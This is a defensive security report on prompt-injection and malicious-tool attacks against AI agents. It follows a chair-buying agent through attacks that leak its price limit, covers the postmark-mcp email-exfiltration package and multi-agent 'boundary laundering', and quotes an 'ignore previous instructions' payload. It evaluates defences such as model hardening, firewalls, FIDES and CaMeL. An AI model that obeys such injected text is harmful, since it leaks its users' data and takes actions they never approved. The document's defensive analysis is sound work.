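Attackers have published malicious tools that people then installed. The clearest case is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. The company behind Postmark had nothing to do with it. The package's first 15 versions worked as advertised, but in September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the package's author a hidden copy of every email.

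Koi Security discovered the change. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but nobody has published a reliable count of the stolen emails. The author removed the package from the public directory, which stopped new downloads but left installed copies in place. People who had already installed it had to delete it themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

This was a real *rug pull*, simpler than the one in the WhatsApp demonstration. The attacker didn't need to mislead the model, because the code copied the emails after the agent had written them correctly. If the chair buyer's mail agent had used it, the package's author would have received every offer to the supplier. Pinning the tool's description wouldn't have caught the change, because the change was in the code. A company could have protected itself by staying on a version it had reviewed, though it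 would have missed any security fixes in later versions.

Malicious add-ons later appeared in much larger numbers in ClawHub, the public directory for OpenClaw agents. In February 2026, Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons it examined there, or about 12%, were malicious. Most came with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords. The attackers mainly deceived people, who ran the program because the instructions looked like a normal part of setup.

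Attackers have also exploited a flaw in MCP software directly. On 2 September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2026-59822 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) reports that it was the first MCP flaw in the catalogue. The flaw was in LiteLLM but is separate from the one OX described. When LiteLLM's login check failed in a certain way, the software continued with an empty login record and let the caller in instead of rejecting them, which engineers call *failing open*.

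The CISA entry is good evidence that at least one attack took place, but the catalogue doesn't record how many attacks there were, who the victims were or what they lost.

### How common are attacks?

We can't answer that question from these reports or from the surveys of exposed servers. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, October 2026) reported verified flaws in tools on 118 MCP servers, about two per affected server. These flaws are possible ways in for an attacker, but some may be hard to reach or lead to nothing valuable.

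Figures on exposure are harder to interpret. ThreatCluster's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Exposed MCP Servers Threaten Sensitive Data* (2026) summarises research by the cloud security company Wiz, which found that one in six cloud environments exposed at least one MCP server to the internet, and that 70% of those servers returned their full list of tools to anonymous callers. This may be intentional for a server that searches public documents, but it is a serious mistake for others. The security company CloudSEK examined one customer's live server that listed and ran its tools without a login. A tool for downloading audio accepted any address, and CloudSEK used it to obtain cloud credentials. As far as anyone knows, CloudSEK found the flaw before any attacker did.

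Catalogues of exploited flaws, by contrast, omit most of the problems this report covers. An entry requires a specific mistake in a specific product, and someone has to notice and report the attack. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to email its price limit to a rival, there may be no faulty line of code to list. Finding only one MCP entry by September 2026 therefore doesn't mean that attacks on agents are rare.

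Victims may not notice either. The company's records would show its own agent making permitted calls with valid credentials. If the rival's page had led the agent to overpay for the chairs, the order would look like the result of poor negotiation. To find the cause, an investigator would need a reason to suspect the order and a record of everything the agent had read before it agreed to the price.

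## Can harmful tool content be detected or resisted as it arrives?

By the time an investigator finds the rival's text in the agent's records, the price limit has already leaked. The company wants its agents to notice such text as it arrives, or to read it and still carry on with the purchase. Several defences aim to achieve this without changing which tools the agents have. Developers train models to ignore injected instructions. Companies can also add filters that check tool results, firewalls that strip down other agents' messages, and planted memories that show an agent an example of a safe refusal.

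### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its version *model hardening*. It used an automated attacker to generate effective prompt injections targeting sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then trained Gemini on these scenarios to ignore the injected instructions and do what the user asked. For the buyer's agent, a training example might pair a web page containing the hidden line about emailing the price limit with an answer that only reports the chair prices. Google DeepMind says the training lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting performance on ordinary tasks.

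Training a model to resist harmful tool content is the most convenient defence, because it comes with the model, covers every tool and adds no delay. But as David C pointed out, training can only make attacks harder. Developers therefore report how often attacks succeed, mostly in *system cards*, the safety reports they publish with new models.

The rates depend heavily on how the hostile text reaches the model. The user types a *direct* injection, while an *indirect* one arrives in something the model reads, such as a web page or a tool result. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often (2.87% versus 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains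 and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. Attacks that reach the buyer's agent through its tools are indirect, so the 99.99% figure is almost irrelevant to it.

Anthropic's tests show how much the setting and the number of attempts matter. VentureBeat took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from that model's system card, and Digital Applied (2026) took the other two from the card for Claude Fable 5:

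| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 with extra safeguards | Graphical interface | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

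A company whose agent browses the web would be unwise to rely on the coding figures. The later test may well have used stronger attacks, so Opus 4.8's higher coding figure doesn't show that it is weaker than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The rates above are for models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, so they may overstate how vulnerable the newest models are.

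### What a low rate means after many attempts

A rival that can publish one web page can publish a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have an even chance after 24 attempts.

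Real attempts usually aren't independent, so repeating them can add much less to the success rate than independence would predict. At the 17.8% per-attempt rate for Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts would succeed at least once about 79% of the time, and 200 would almost certainly succeed. In the test, the rate after 200 attempts was 79%.

One likely reason is that some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose an injection has a 10% chance of success per attempt on a tenth of all tasks and no chance on the rest. The average is again 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on each task would succeed on only about 10% of the tasks. Repeating the same text may also just produce the same refusal.

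Dependence between attempts can help the attacker too, who can learn from each failure and make later attempts stronger. The rival could also practise on the same commercial model under its own account and publish only text that has already worked there. The company would then face a single attempt, with a chance of success far above the published average.

It also matters whether a success rate is measured per attempt or per scenario. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the figure already accounts for repetition. Even a score of zero doesn't rule out failures, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% per attempt would resist 200 independent attempts about 13% of the time.

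### Filters on what tools return

A *filter* is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks text before the agent acts on it. Google uses such filters to protect Gemini and also gives the model reminders about security. The company also removes suspicious links, asks users to confirm some actions, and notifies them about threats it has dealt with.

The classifiers and reminders deal with the hostile text itself. Removing links and asking for confirmation can still help after the text has misled the model. In the chair purchase, removing links wouldn't stop the agent from emailing its price limit, but a confirmation page that showed an unfamiliar address might. Confirmation helps only if every way of sending data out of the system requires it. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let injected text extract data without any action by the user.

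Recognising hostile text is hard because harmless text often contains instructions too. For example, a supplier may email a buyer asking them to confirm a delivery address by Friday. A filter has to assess whether following an instruction would serve the user, which depends on the task as well as the wording.

False alarms add up over a long task, as an attacker's attempts do. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of tasks that involve 20 results and 63% of those that involve 100. A filter that seems accurate on single web pages could therefore often interrupt an agent that reads many of them. Even on the short tasks in MCP Security Bench, a filter noticeably reduced task completion.

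### When the attacker knows the defence

Defences tend to look better against attacks written without knowledge of them. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence, or observes what it blocks, and revises the attack. Google DeepMind tested its own defences for Gemini and several from other researchers. SecurityBrief UK quotes DeepMind's finding that basic defences greatly reduced the success of simple, fixed attacks but did less well against adaptive ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* therefore describes continuous testing with adaptive attacks instead of one test before release.

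Research on jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its rules, supports the same conclusion. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that fixed attacks succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from adaptive attacks, which usually succeeded within the first one or two revisions.

A low success rate may therefore mean only that the test attacks were weak, a problem that Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* also raises. Gemini 4 Carbon may be an example, because PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* says it is the only known benchmark in which attacks on that model have succeeded. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. But if its claim is right, a company that relied on any other benchmark would have thought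 the model immune.

Filters and training can still be worthwhile. Google argues that they push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot or need more resources. A chair manufacturer willing to spend only an afternoon on hidden text might give up, while a criminal group with thousands of possible victims could justify much more effort.

### A firewall between two agents

The buyer's agent also reads messages from the supplier's agent, which may try to manipulate it. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, argue that detection is poorly suited to this setting because the attacks resemble normal business. An outside agent can gradually collect information it shouldn't have by asking a series of reasonable questions. Their system instead uses two firewalls to let through only the kinds of information the task needs.

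The first, the Language Converter Firewall, handles incoming messages. In the paper's main example, an assistant plans a trip with a travel company's agent:

1. A language model turns the travel agent's message into labelled fields, such as the price per night and the type of room.
2. Ordinary code checks each field against a fixed specification. A price must be a number, a room type must come from a short list, and the code deletes anything that has no field.
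3. The code replaces names, which can contain any text, with labels such as "hotel_1". If someone names a hotel "ignore previous instructions", the assistant sees only the label. The code puts the real name back in the assistant's reply.

Suppose the supplier's agent writes that its chairs cost $135, that the offer is too good to miss, and that company policy requires the buyer to state its maximum price. The buyer's agent would receive only the price, 135, because the specification has no field for sales pitches or requests for the buyer's maximum price.

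Hostile text can still mislead the language model in the first step, and the second step won't catch every resulting error, although Abdelnabi and colleagues say it will. If the text led the model to write $125 instead of $135, the code would accept it, because $125 is also a valid price. The firewall can block instructions in a message but can't ensure that the information in it is true.

The second firewall, for data abstraction, controls what the assistant receives about its user. A language model rewrites the user's data first, so that a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". This model receives neither the outside agent's messages nor the assistant's query, so a manipulative message can't influence what it reveals. The firewall would do little to protect the $140 limit, though, because the buyer's agent needs the exact figure to determine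 when to stop bargaining.

Abdelnabi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 derive the rules from records of earlier conversations. For the incoming fields, they gave it only harmless conversations, because hostile ones might have led it to include fields that only an attacker would want, such as a full medical history. For the data rules, they gave it both kinds, because harmless conversations alone might have made the rules too permissive and hostile ones alone might have made them too strict.

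The researchers tested the firewalls with ConVerse, a benchmark of 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. Some attacks tried to extract private data. Others tried to manipulate the assistant, for instance into changing the user's preferences or misusing its email and calendar tools. The same model played the assistant and the outside agent, so that neither had the advantage of being more capable. GPT-5 judged the results against criteria written in advance. For travel planning, the success rates were as follows:

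| Model | Privacy attacks, no firewall | Both firewalls | Manipulation, no firewall | Both firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 8% | 55% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 9% | 33% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 8% | 19% | 1% |

Travel planning was easier to protect than the other two areas. Across all three, the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 85% to 10% on GPT-5 and from 73% to 17% on Claude Sonnet 4. The paper summarizes its privacy results as a reduction of 80 to 90%, which is accurate for GPT-5 but slightly too high for Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate fell by 77%.

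When the firewalls were tested separately on GPT-5, the language converter alone cut the success rate of manipulation attacks from 55% to 1%, so the data firewall added no measurable protection against them. The rate with both firewalls was 3%, but the difference is only about two attacks and could be chance. Protecting privacy required both firewalls, since privacy attacks still succeeded 29% of the time with the data firewall alone and 21% with the language converter alone.

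The firewalls did little harm to the assistants' ordinary work. The rated quality of the travel plans rose for three of the four models and barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. During privacy attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans covered 96% of the required sub-goals, up from 83% without the firewalls, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell from 91% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the firewalls remove irrelevant detail and distracting manipulation, which would help a weaker model most.

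These results are much better than those for most filters, but the attacks came from a general benchmark and don't appear to have been designed to get past the firewalls. The fixed specification also limits where the system works. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that a general search tool can't restrict language this way, because the model has to read ordinary text. The company could put a firewall between its agent and the supplier's, but the rival's web page would still arrive in full through the search tool.

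### Warnings planted in memory

Another defence tries to stop hostile text from spreading once it has reached one agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Peigné and colleagues (2025) in which seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. One compromised agent sent the others malicious prompts that could lead them to set off a destructive reaction.

The researchers planted a false memory in each agent, which they called a vaccine. In the *passive* version, the agent remembered receiving a malicious prompt and safely refusing it. In the *active* version, it also remembered warning the other agents. They measured robustness as the share of runs without an explosion, and cooperation as the agents' willingness to accept harmless but unusual requests:

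| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine cut the share of runs that ended in an explosion from 23.3% to 10%, with no loss of cooperation. Both vaccines also balanced safety and helpfulness better than instructing the agents to be careful. An example of a refusal may teach the agents more precisely what to refuse, whereas a general warning can make them suspicious of everything unusual.

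The robustness figures equal 23, 25 and 27 out of 30, so each could come from as few as 30 runs. In that case, the active vaccine prevented only four explosions, and chance could explain the improvement. Even with this vaccine, one run in ten ended in an explosion, which a real laboratory could not accept.

Vaccines work because agents rely on their memories, and attackers can exploit the same reliance. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that one poisoned entry in a shared memory can affect every agent that searches it. It also warns that an agent may retrieve another agent's record of an event as if it were general knowledge. In Trail of Bits' demonstration, the web agent saved a hostile instruction as a user preference and followed it later. An attacker who could write to the chair buyer's shared memory might plant a false example of the mail agent safely registering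 a price limit with a supplier.

### Refusals, false alarms and delay

An agent that resists an attack may still fail to finish its task. The security company Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores but responded to attacks differently. Opus usually explained what was wrong with the injected instruction and returned an empty answer in only 1% of test cases, while Fable did so in 61%. An orchestrator that receives an empty answer might pass the work to a less careful agent, as it might after an explicit refusal. An empty answer would also suit an attacker who only wanted to stop the task.

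Reco's figures describe responses to attacks, so they don't show how often either model would refuse harmless work. Anthropic has published some evidence on that, though mostly about misuse by users. It reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's misuse safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Those requests went to a weaker model instead of failing, which is a sensible way to limit the disruption from a false alarm. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate requests in cybersecurity coding tests, though the two changes may have separate causes.

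The defences also differ in speed. Trained resistance adds no delay, and a vaccine adds only a little text for the model to read. A filter has to check every tool result. The language converter needs an extra model call for every incoming message, and the data firewall needs another whenever the assistant looks up the user's data. Grigor and colleagues timed ordinary calls to commercial models at about one to five seconds. At that speed, the language converter would add perhaps 20 to 100 seconds to a negotiation with 20 incoming messages, which hardly matters when buying office chairs. But a false alarm that needs the purchasing manager's decision could hold up the order until the next morning.

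## Can a system be built so that data from tools cannot give orders?

Training, filters and firewalls all depend at least partly on a model handling hostile text correctly. Other designs assume that the text will sometimes fool the model, and use ordinary software to decide whether each tool call goes ahead. This software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks calls that outsiders' data has influenced in a forbidden way, without judging whether the data is hostile.

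### Two labels on every piece of data

*Information-flow control* means labelling data by origin and secrecy, and enforcing rules about where data with each label may go. The idea dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents, using two labels for each piece of data. The first marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. The second marks it as public or private, or lists who may read it.

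When the software combines two pieces of data, it labels the result with the restrictions from both. A report based on a trusted file and an untrusted web page is labeled untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

It's hard to tell which parts of its context a model used to write something. The simplest safe rule is to treat everything it writes as derived from everything it has read, but then reading a single web page makes all its later output untrusted. To avoid this, the agent's software can store outside text in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the text to a tool without reading it.

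In the chair purchase, hidden text on the rival's page asks for the buyer's price limit by email. A system with labels could deal with it like this:

1. The software labels the manager's instructions trusted. It labels the $140 limit private and stores it in a variable.
2. The agent searches for chair prices. The model hasn't seen the limit, so the search query can't reveal it.
3. The software labels the search result untrusted and stores it in another variable.
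4. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and extracts the prices and contact details. The hidden text fools it into giving the rival's address as the supplier's. The software labels its answer untrusted, because it came from an untrusted page.
5. The agent tries to email that address. The company's rule is that a recipient must come from trusted data, so the software blocks the call.
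6. The agent emails the approved supplier instead, and mentions a market price from the page. The software allows this, because the rule lets untrusted data into the body of a message. It would still block a message that contained the private limit.

The result of step 5 doesn't depend on how persuasive the hidden text is, but the agent has to bargain without seeing its limit. A small program could compare each offer with the limit and return only "yes" or "no", but the company would have to make an exception for that answer, because it reveals something about the limit, which is private.

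### FIDES: checking labels at every call

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built such a system, called FIDES. Its two basic rules are that untrusted data may not influence the choice of an action with consequences, and that private data may go only to people entitled to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for particular arguments, as in step 6.

The secrecy guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emailed one supplier when the limit was above $130 and another when it was lower, an observer could infer which was the case from who got the email. Costa and colleagues say that preventing such inferences would rule out too many useful tool calls.

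FIDES also assumes that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't address tool poisoning. If the rival's currency converter had a hostile description, the software would treat that text as trusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated workplaces. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate tests:

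| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

FIDES completes an average of 50% of tasks across the four workplaces, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The paper's summary reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent is under the same label checks. GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so the drop would probably be smaller with current models.

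The zero in the last row depends on some judgement. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with label checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and decided that none was real. Across their tests, some such cases were ones where the software had blocked the harmful call, and others were ones where the rules allowed the action or the attack had only altered some text. Judging attacks this way is a fair test of what FIDES promises, but a manager who read the altered text might still call the attack a success.

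The labels were also unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't do this because it doesn't know which field the next attack will use.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading more strictly. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It then writes a complete program for the task before the agent has called any tools. For the chair purchase, the program might look like this:

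```
page = search("bulk office chair prices")
price = extract(page, "lowest price for one chair", number)
if price < 130:
    email(approved_supplier, f"We can get similar chairs for ${price}.")
else:
    email(approved_supplier, "Please send us your best offer.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The `extract` step uses a second, quarantined model that can read the page but can't call tools. The planner never sees the page.

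This design guarantees *control-flow integrity*, meaning the agent can only follow paths already in the program. If the hidden text led the quarantined model to report a price of $500, the agent would send the second email instead of the first, but the text couldn't add a step that emails the rival.

The attacker could still corrupt the data within a valid plan. For instance, if the program took the supplier's address from the page, the rival could substitute its own. CaMeL therefore also tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks them against the company's policies before each call.

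Like FIDES, CaMeL relies on trustworthy tool descriptions. It also needs more detailed ones, because the planner has to write code that handles a tool's output without having seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes adding these details as modest work that developers do once for each set of tools.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested it on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks and found that giving every agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the plan was already fixed when the agents learned that they needed another step.

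### What happens when a second agent joins

CaMeL protects each agent from its own tools, but an agent's planner has to trust its user, and in a team the user is often another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows how an attacker can exploit this with three agents that all used CaMeL and GPT-5.2. A person asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack:

1. The database agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained an instruction to email them to an outside address. Its planner never saw the records, so it followed its original plan.
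2. The orchestrator's program had the records summarised and put the summary into a request to the notification agent. The orchestrator's planner never saw the text either.
3. The notification agent received the whole request as its user's instructions. Its planner read the hostile sentence and wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outside address.

This is a case of boundary laundering. The paper also proves that the problem extends beyond this example. Suppose a team has at least two agents, and one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data. If the agents are flexible enough to use one call's result in their next request, some task will lead one of them to put that data into another agent's instructions. The team then lacks control-flow integrity, even though each agent has it. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

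The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and variables, which it can use but not read. The interpreter blocks any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. In the example, the notification agent's planner would read only "send the attached summary to Julie".

The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models:

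| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The last two rows differ by only about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, so the benchmark gives little indication of how much multi-CaMeL adds. The Slack example and the proof are better evidence that it is needed. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was an average of 3.2 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on each agent.

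Running CaMeL on each agent may be enough to stop some attacks on teams of agents. When the agents in OMNI-LEAK used CaMeL, the database agent's planner never read the poisoned field, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are very few, but CaMeL's design also gives good reason to expect this result.

Multi-CaMeL needs no hand-written labels to protect the instructions, because the interpreter treats all tool output as data. But it covers only teams in which each agent takes requests from a single parent. It also doesn't extend easily to the supplier's agent, because the buyer can't check which software another company runs. The buyer's software should mark the whole bid untrusted even if it arrives labeled as trusted, because that label is only the supplier's claim.

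Triedman's group, which did the original study of control-flow hijacking, has also proposed a defence for teams of agents, called ControlValve. It works out in advance which agents may call which others during a task, adds rules for each call, and blocks everything else. If the chair purchase didn't require running code, a false error on a web page couldn't trigger a call to the analysis agent to run a file. But the purchase does require email, so preventing a leak to the rival would depend on the rules for calling the mail agent.

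### SAFEFLOW: a model that can change the labels

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses numerical trust levels instead of fixed labels. Every user, agent and outside source has a level, and data takes the level of its source. An agent can act on data at its own level. It can read less trusted data but not act on it, and it can't see data that is too sensitive for its level. A *verifier* can change a level if it decides that the change is safe and necessary for the task.

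The verifier is itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tests. SAFEFLOW relied mostly on the verifier there, because users and outside sources started each test at the same level, so the levels alone weren't enough to distinguish a manager's request from a stranger's web page. Hostile text could fool the verifier too, which makes SAFEFLOW more like a filter than like FIDES.

SAFEFLOW still did very well in tests. In 332 scenarios with misleading web pages and apps, ten models took unsafe actions 56% to 79% of the time without SAFEFLOW and never with it. These scenarios seem to have targeted the agent, not the verifier. In another 25 scenarios, with two to five agents each, GPT-4.1 completed one without SAFEFLOW and all 25 with it. But those scenarios tested whether agents could share resources, such as a document that several of them were editing. They didn't include hostile text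 passing between agents, or agents from different organisations.

Outside sources can also gain trust over time by avoiding violations. The paper suggests requiring a trust score above 0.98. With its starting values, and if every operation counts equally, a source would reach that after 49 operations without a violation. A patient attacker could do this fairly easily, since the postmark-mcp package worked as advertised for 15 versions before it started copying emails.

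### Rules and records between organisations

SAGA, by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, controls which agents may contact each other, including agents with different owners. In the chair purchase, it would work as follows:

1. The supplier registers its agent with a central service called the Provider. It lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each of them can have.
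2. The buyer's agent asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks the supplier's list and hands over one key.
3. The buyer's agent uses the key to get a token from the supplier's agent. The token expires after a set time or number of requests.
4. The two agents then communicate directly. When the token runs out, the buyer's agent needs another key.

Each owner therefore sets the permissions for contacting its agent and can withdraw them later. Both companies must rely on the same Provider, and the design assumes that it follows the rules. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes a Provider that keeps the directory of agents and enforces contact policies, so an attacker who took it over could probably do a lot of damage.

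Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks on SAGA, which blocked seven, including the use of stolen tokens, expired tokens and false identities. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long it could communicate. An agent misled by a web page would also have a valid token. One example policy in the paper allows an agent 15 keys, and one test allowed 10 requests per token. Together, those settings would let a hijacked agent send 150 requests before it needed new permission, although it could leak a price limit in a single request.

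SAGA is at least cheap to run. It added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and 6 minutes.

*BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a *blockchain*, a shared record that no single party can secretly change. Agents from different organisations register their identities there and record the tasks they exchange. Owners of data and services can also publish access rules, which the system enforces automatically. These records would help an investigator trace a bad order through several companies' agents, although they wouldn't show everything each agent had read.

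BlockA2A is much less convincing as a defence against prompt injection. It checks the text an agent receives against a hash on the blockchain, but a matching hash, like a signature, doesn't show whether hostile text had already influenced the sender. BlockA2A can also restrict agents that behave suspiciously, but only after it detects them.

The paper says that empirical evaluations show BlockA2A neutralising prompt-based attacks, but the part of the evaluation on these attacks only explains how the system should respond to each type. Zou and colleagues measured delays of up to 64 milliseconds for routine operations and 135 milliseconds for flagging a suspicious agent. They used a test blockchain on a single server, so a real network would be slower. Their follow-up, *InterSAGE* (2026), replaces the blockchain with ordinary cryptography and adds signed descriptions of agents' skills and tools.

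### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

Labels follow data through the agent's own software but can't follow it into a program that the agent runs. If the analysis agent runs a hostile script, the script can open files and connect to the internet without making a tool call, so the agent's software has nothing to check.

A *sandbox* deals with this by isolating the program from the rest of the computer. The company could give the analysis agent's programs a copy of the suppliers' quotes, no other files and no internet connection. A hostile script could still run, but there would be little for it to steal and no direct way to send it out. The script's output would still be untrusted, because it could contain instructions for the next agent. Sandboxes can also have flaws. Li and colleagues cite an attack by Euler on Auto-GPT, an early agent, in which a web page led the agent to run hostile code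 that escaped its sandbox.

*Least privilege* means giving each program only the permissions it needs. It also limits damage when every label is correct and nobody is attacking, because a model can misread an honest request or choose a bad way to carry it out. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) argues that permissions should belong to a task instead of to an agent. The mail agent could have permission to write to three approved suppliers about this purchase until Friday, and lose it when the purchase ends.

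A2A partly supports this. Since version 1.0, an agent can pause a task and ask for authorization, and the request passes up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY points out that the standard doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Two companies would have to agree on these terms separately.

### When the next step depends on the page

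Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions from outside. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose amount and recipient are in a file. FIDES is supposed to block many tasks like this, because the software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks as ones in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return.

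FIDES has a partial solution. The quarantined model can read the untrusted text and return a very restricted answer, such as "yes" or "no", or one choice from a short list. The main model can safely read that answer because it cannot contain an instruction. For example, the buyer's agent could ask whether a supplier's email contains a new offer, then choose between two approved actions based on the answer.

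Hostile text can still cause wrong answers, and the effects of those answers can combine. An attacker who controlled 20 yes-or-no answers in a row could choose from about a million sequences (2²⁰). Each step would be an action the designer had allowed, but nobody may have considered the combination.

### False data that contains no instruction

Suppose the rival's page falsely says that the supplier's chairs failed a safety test. The claim isn't an instruction, and a careful human buyer would take it into account. The software can label the claim untrusted, but if it then stops the claim from influencing the agent's choice of supplier, the agent will also have to ignore genuine safety warnings on the web.

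Missing information causes the same problem. Costa and colleagues describe an email that gets the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person without breaking any rule. A stricter rule could require the contents of a message to be trusted too, but that would also prevent the agent from summarising genuine emails.

Mistakes can have this effect without an attacker. In the maintenance tasks, agents that couldn't find data for the requested period sometimes returned data for a different one, and the agents that had made the request went ahead without noticing. Their plans were already fixed and included no check of the dates. When buying the chairs, the company could require prices from two independent sources, or have its software reject any offer far from what it paid last time. A cryptographic proof of where a price came from would help only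 if that source was reliable.

### Wrong labels and too many approvals

Someone also has to decide what counts as trusted. Suppose the purchasing manager forwards a supplier's email to the agent with the note "please deal with this". If the software trusts the whole message because the manager sent it, the supplier can give the agent orders. If it marks the whole message untrusted, the agent can't act on the manager's request. Labelling the two parts separately solves this only if the email program reliably keeps them apart.

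The software that tracks labels can also have flaws. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* discusses one that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program marks a supplier as approved, then removes the approval if a web page mentions a recall. If the page doesn't mention one, the program skips the removal step, and the approval may keep its trusted label even though it depended on the page's content. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter and has the same flaw.

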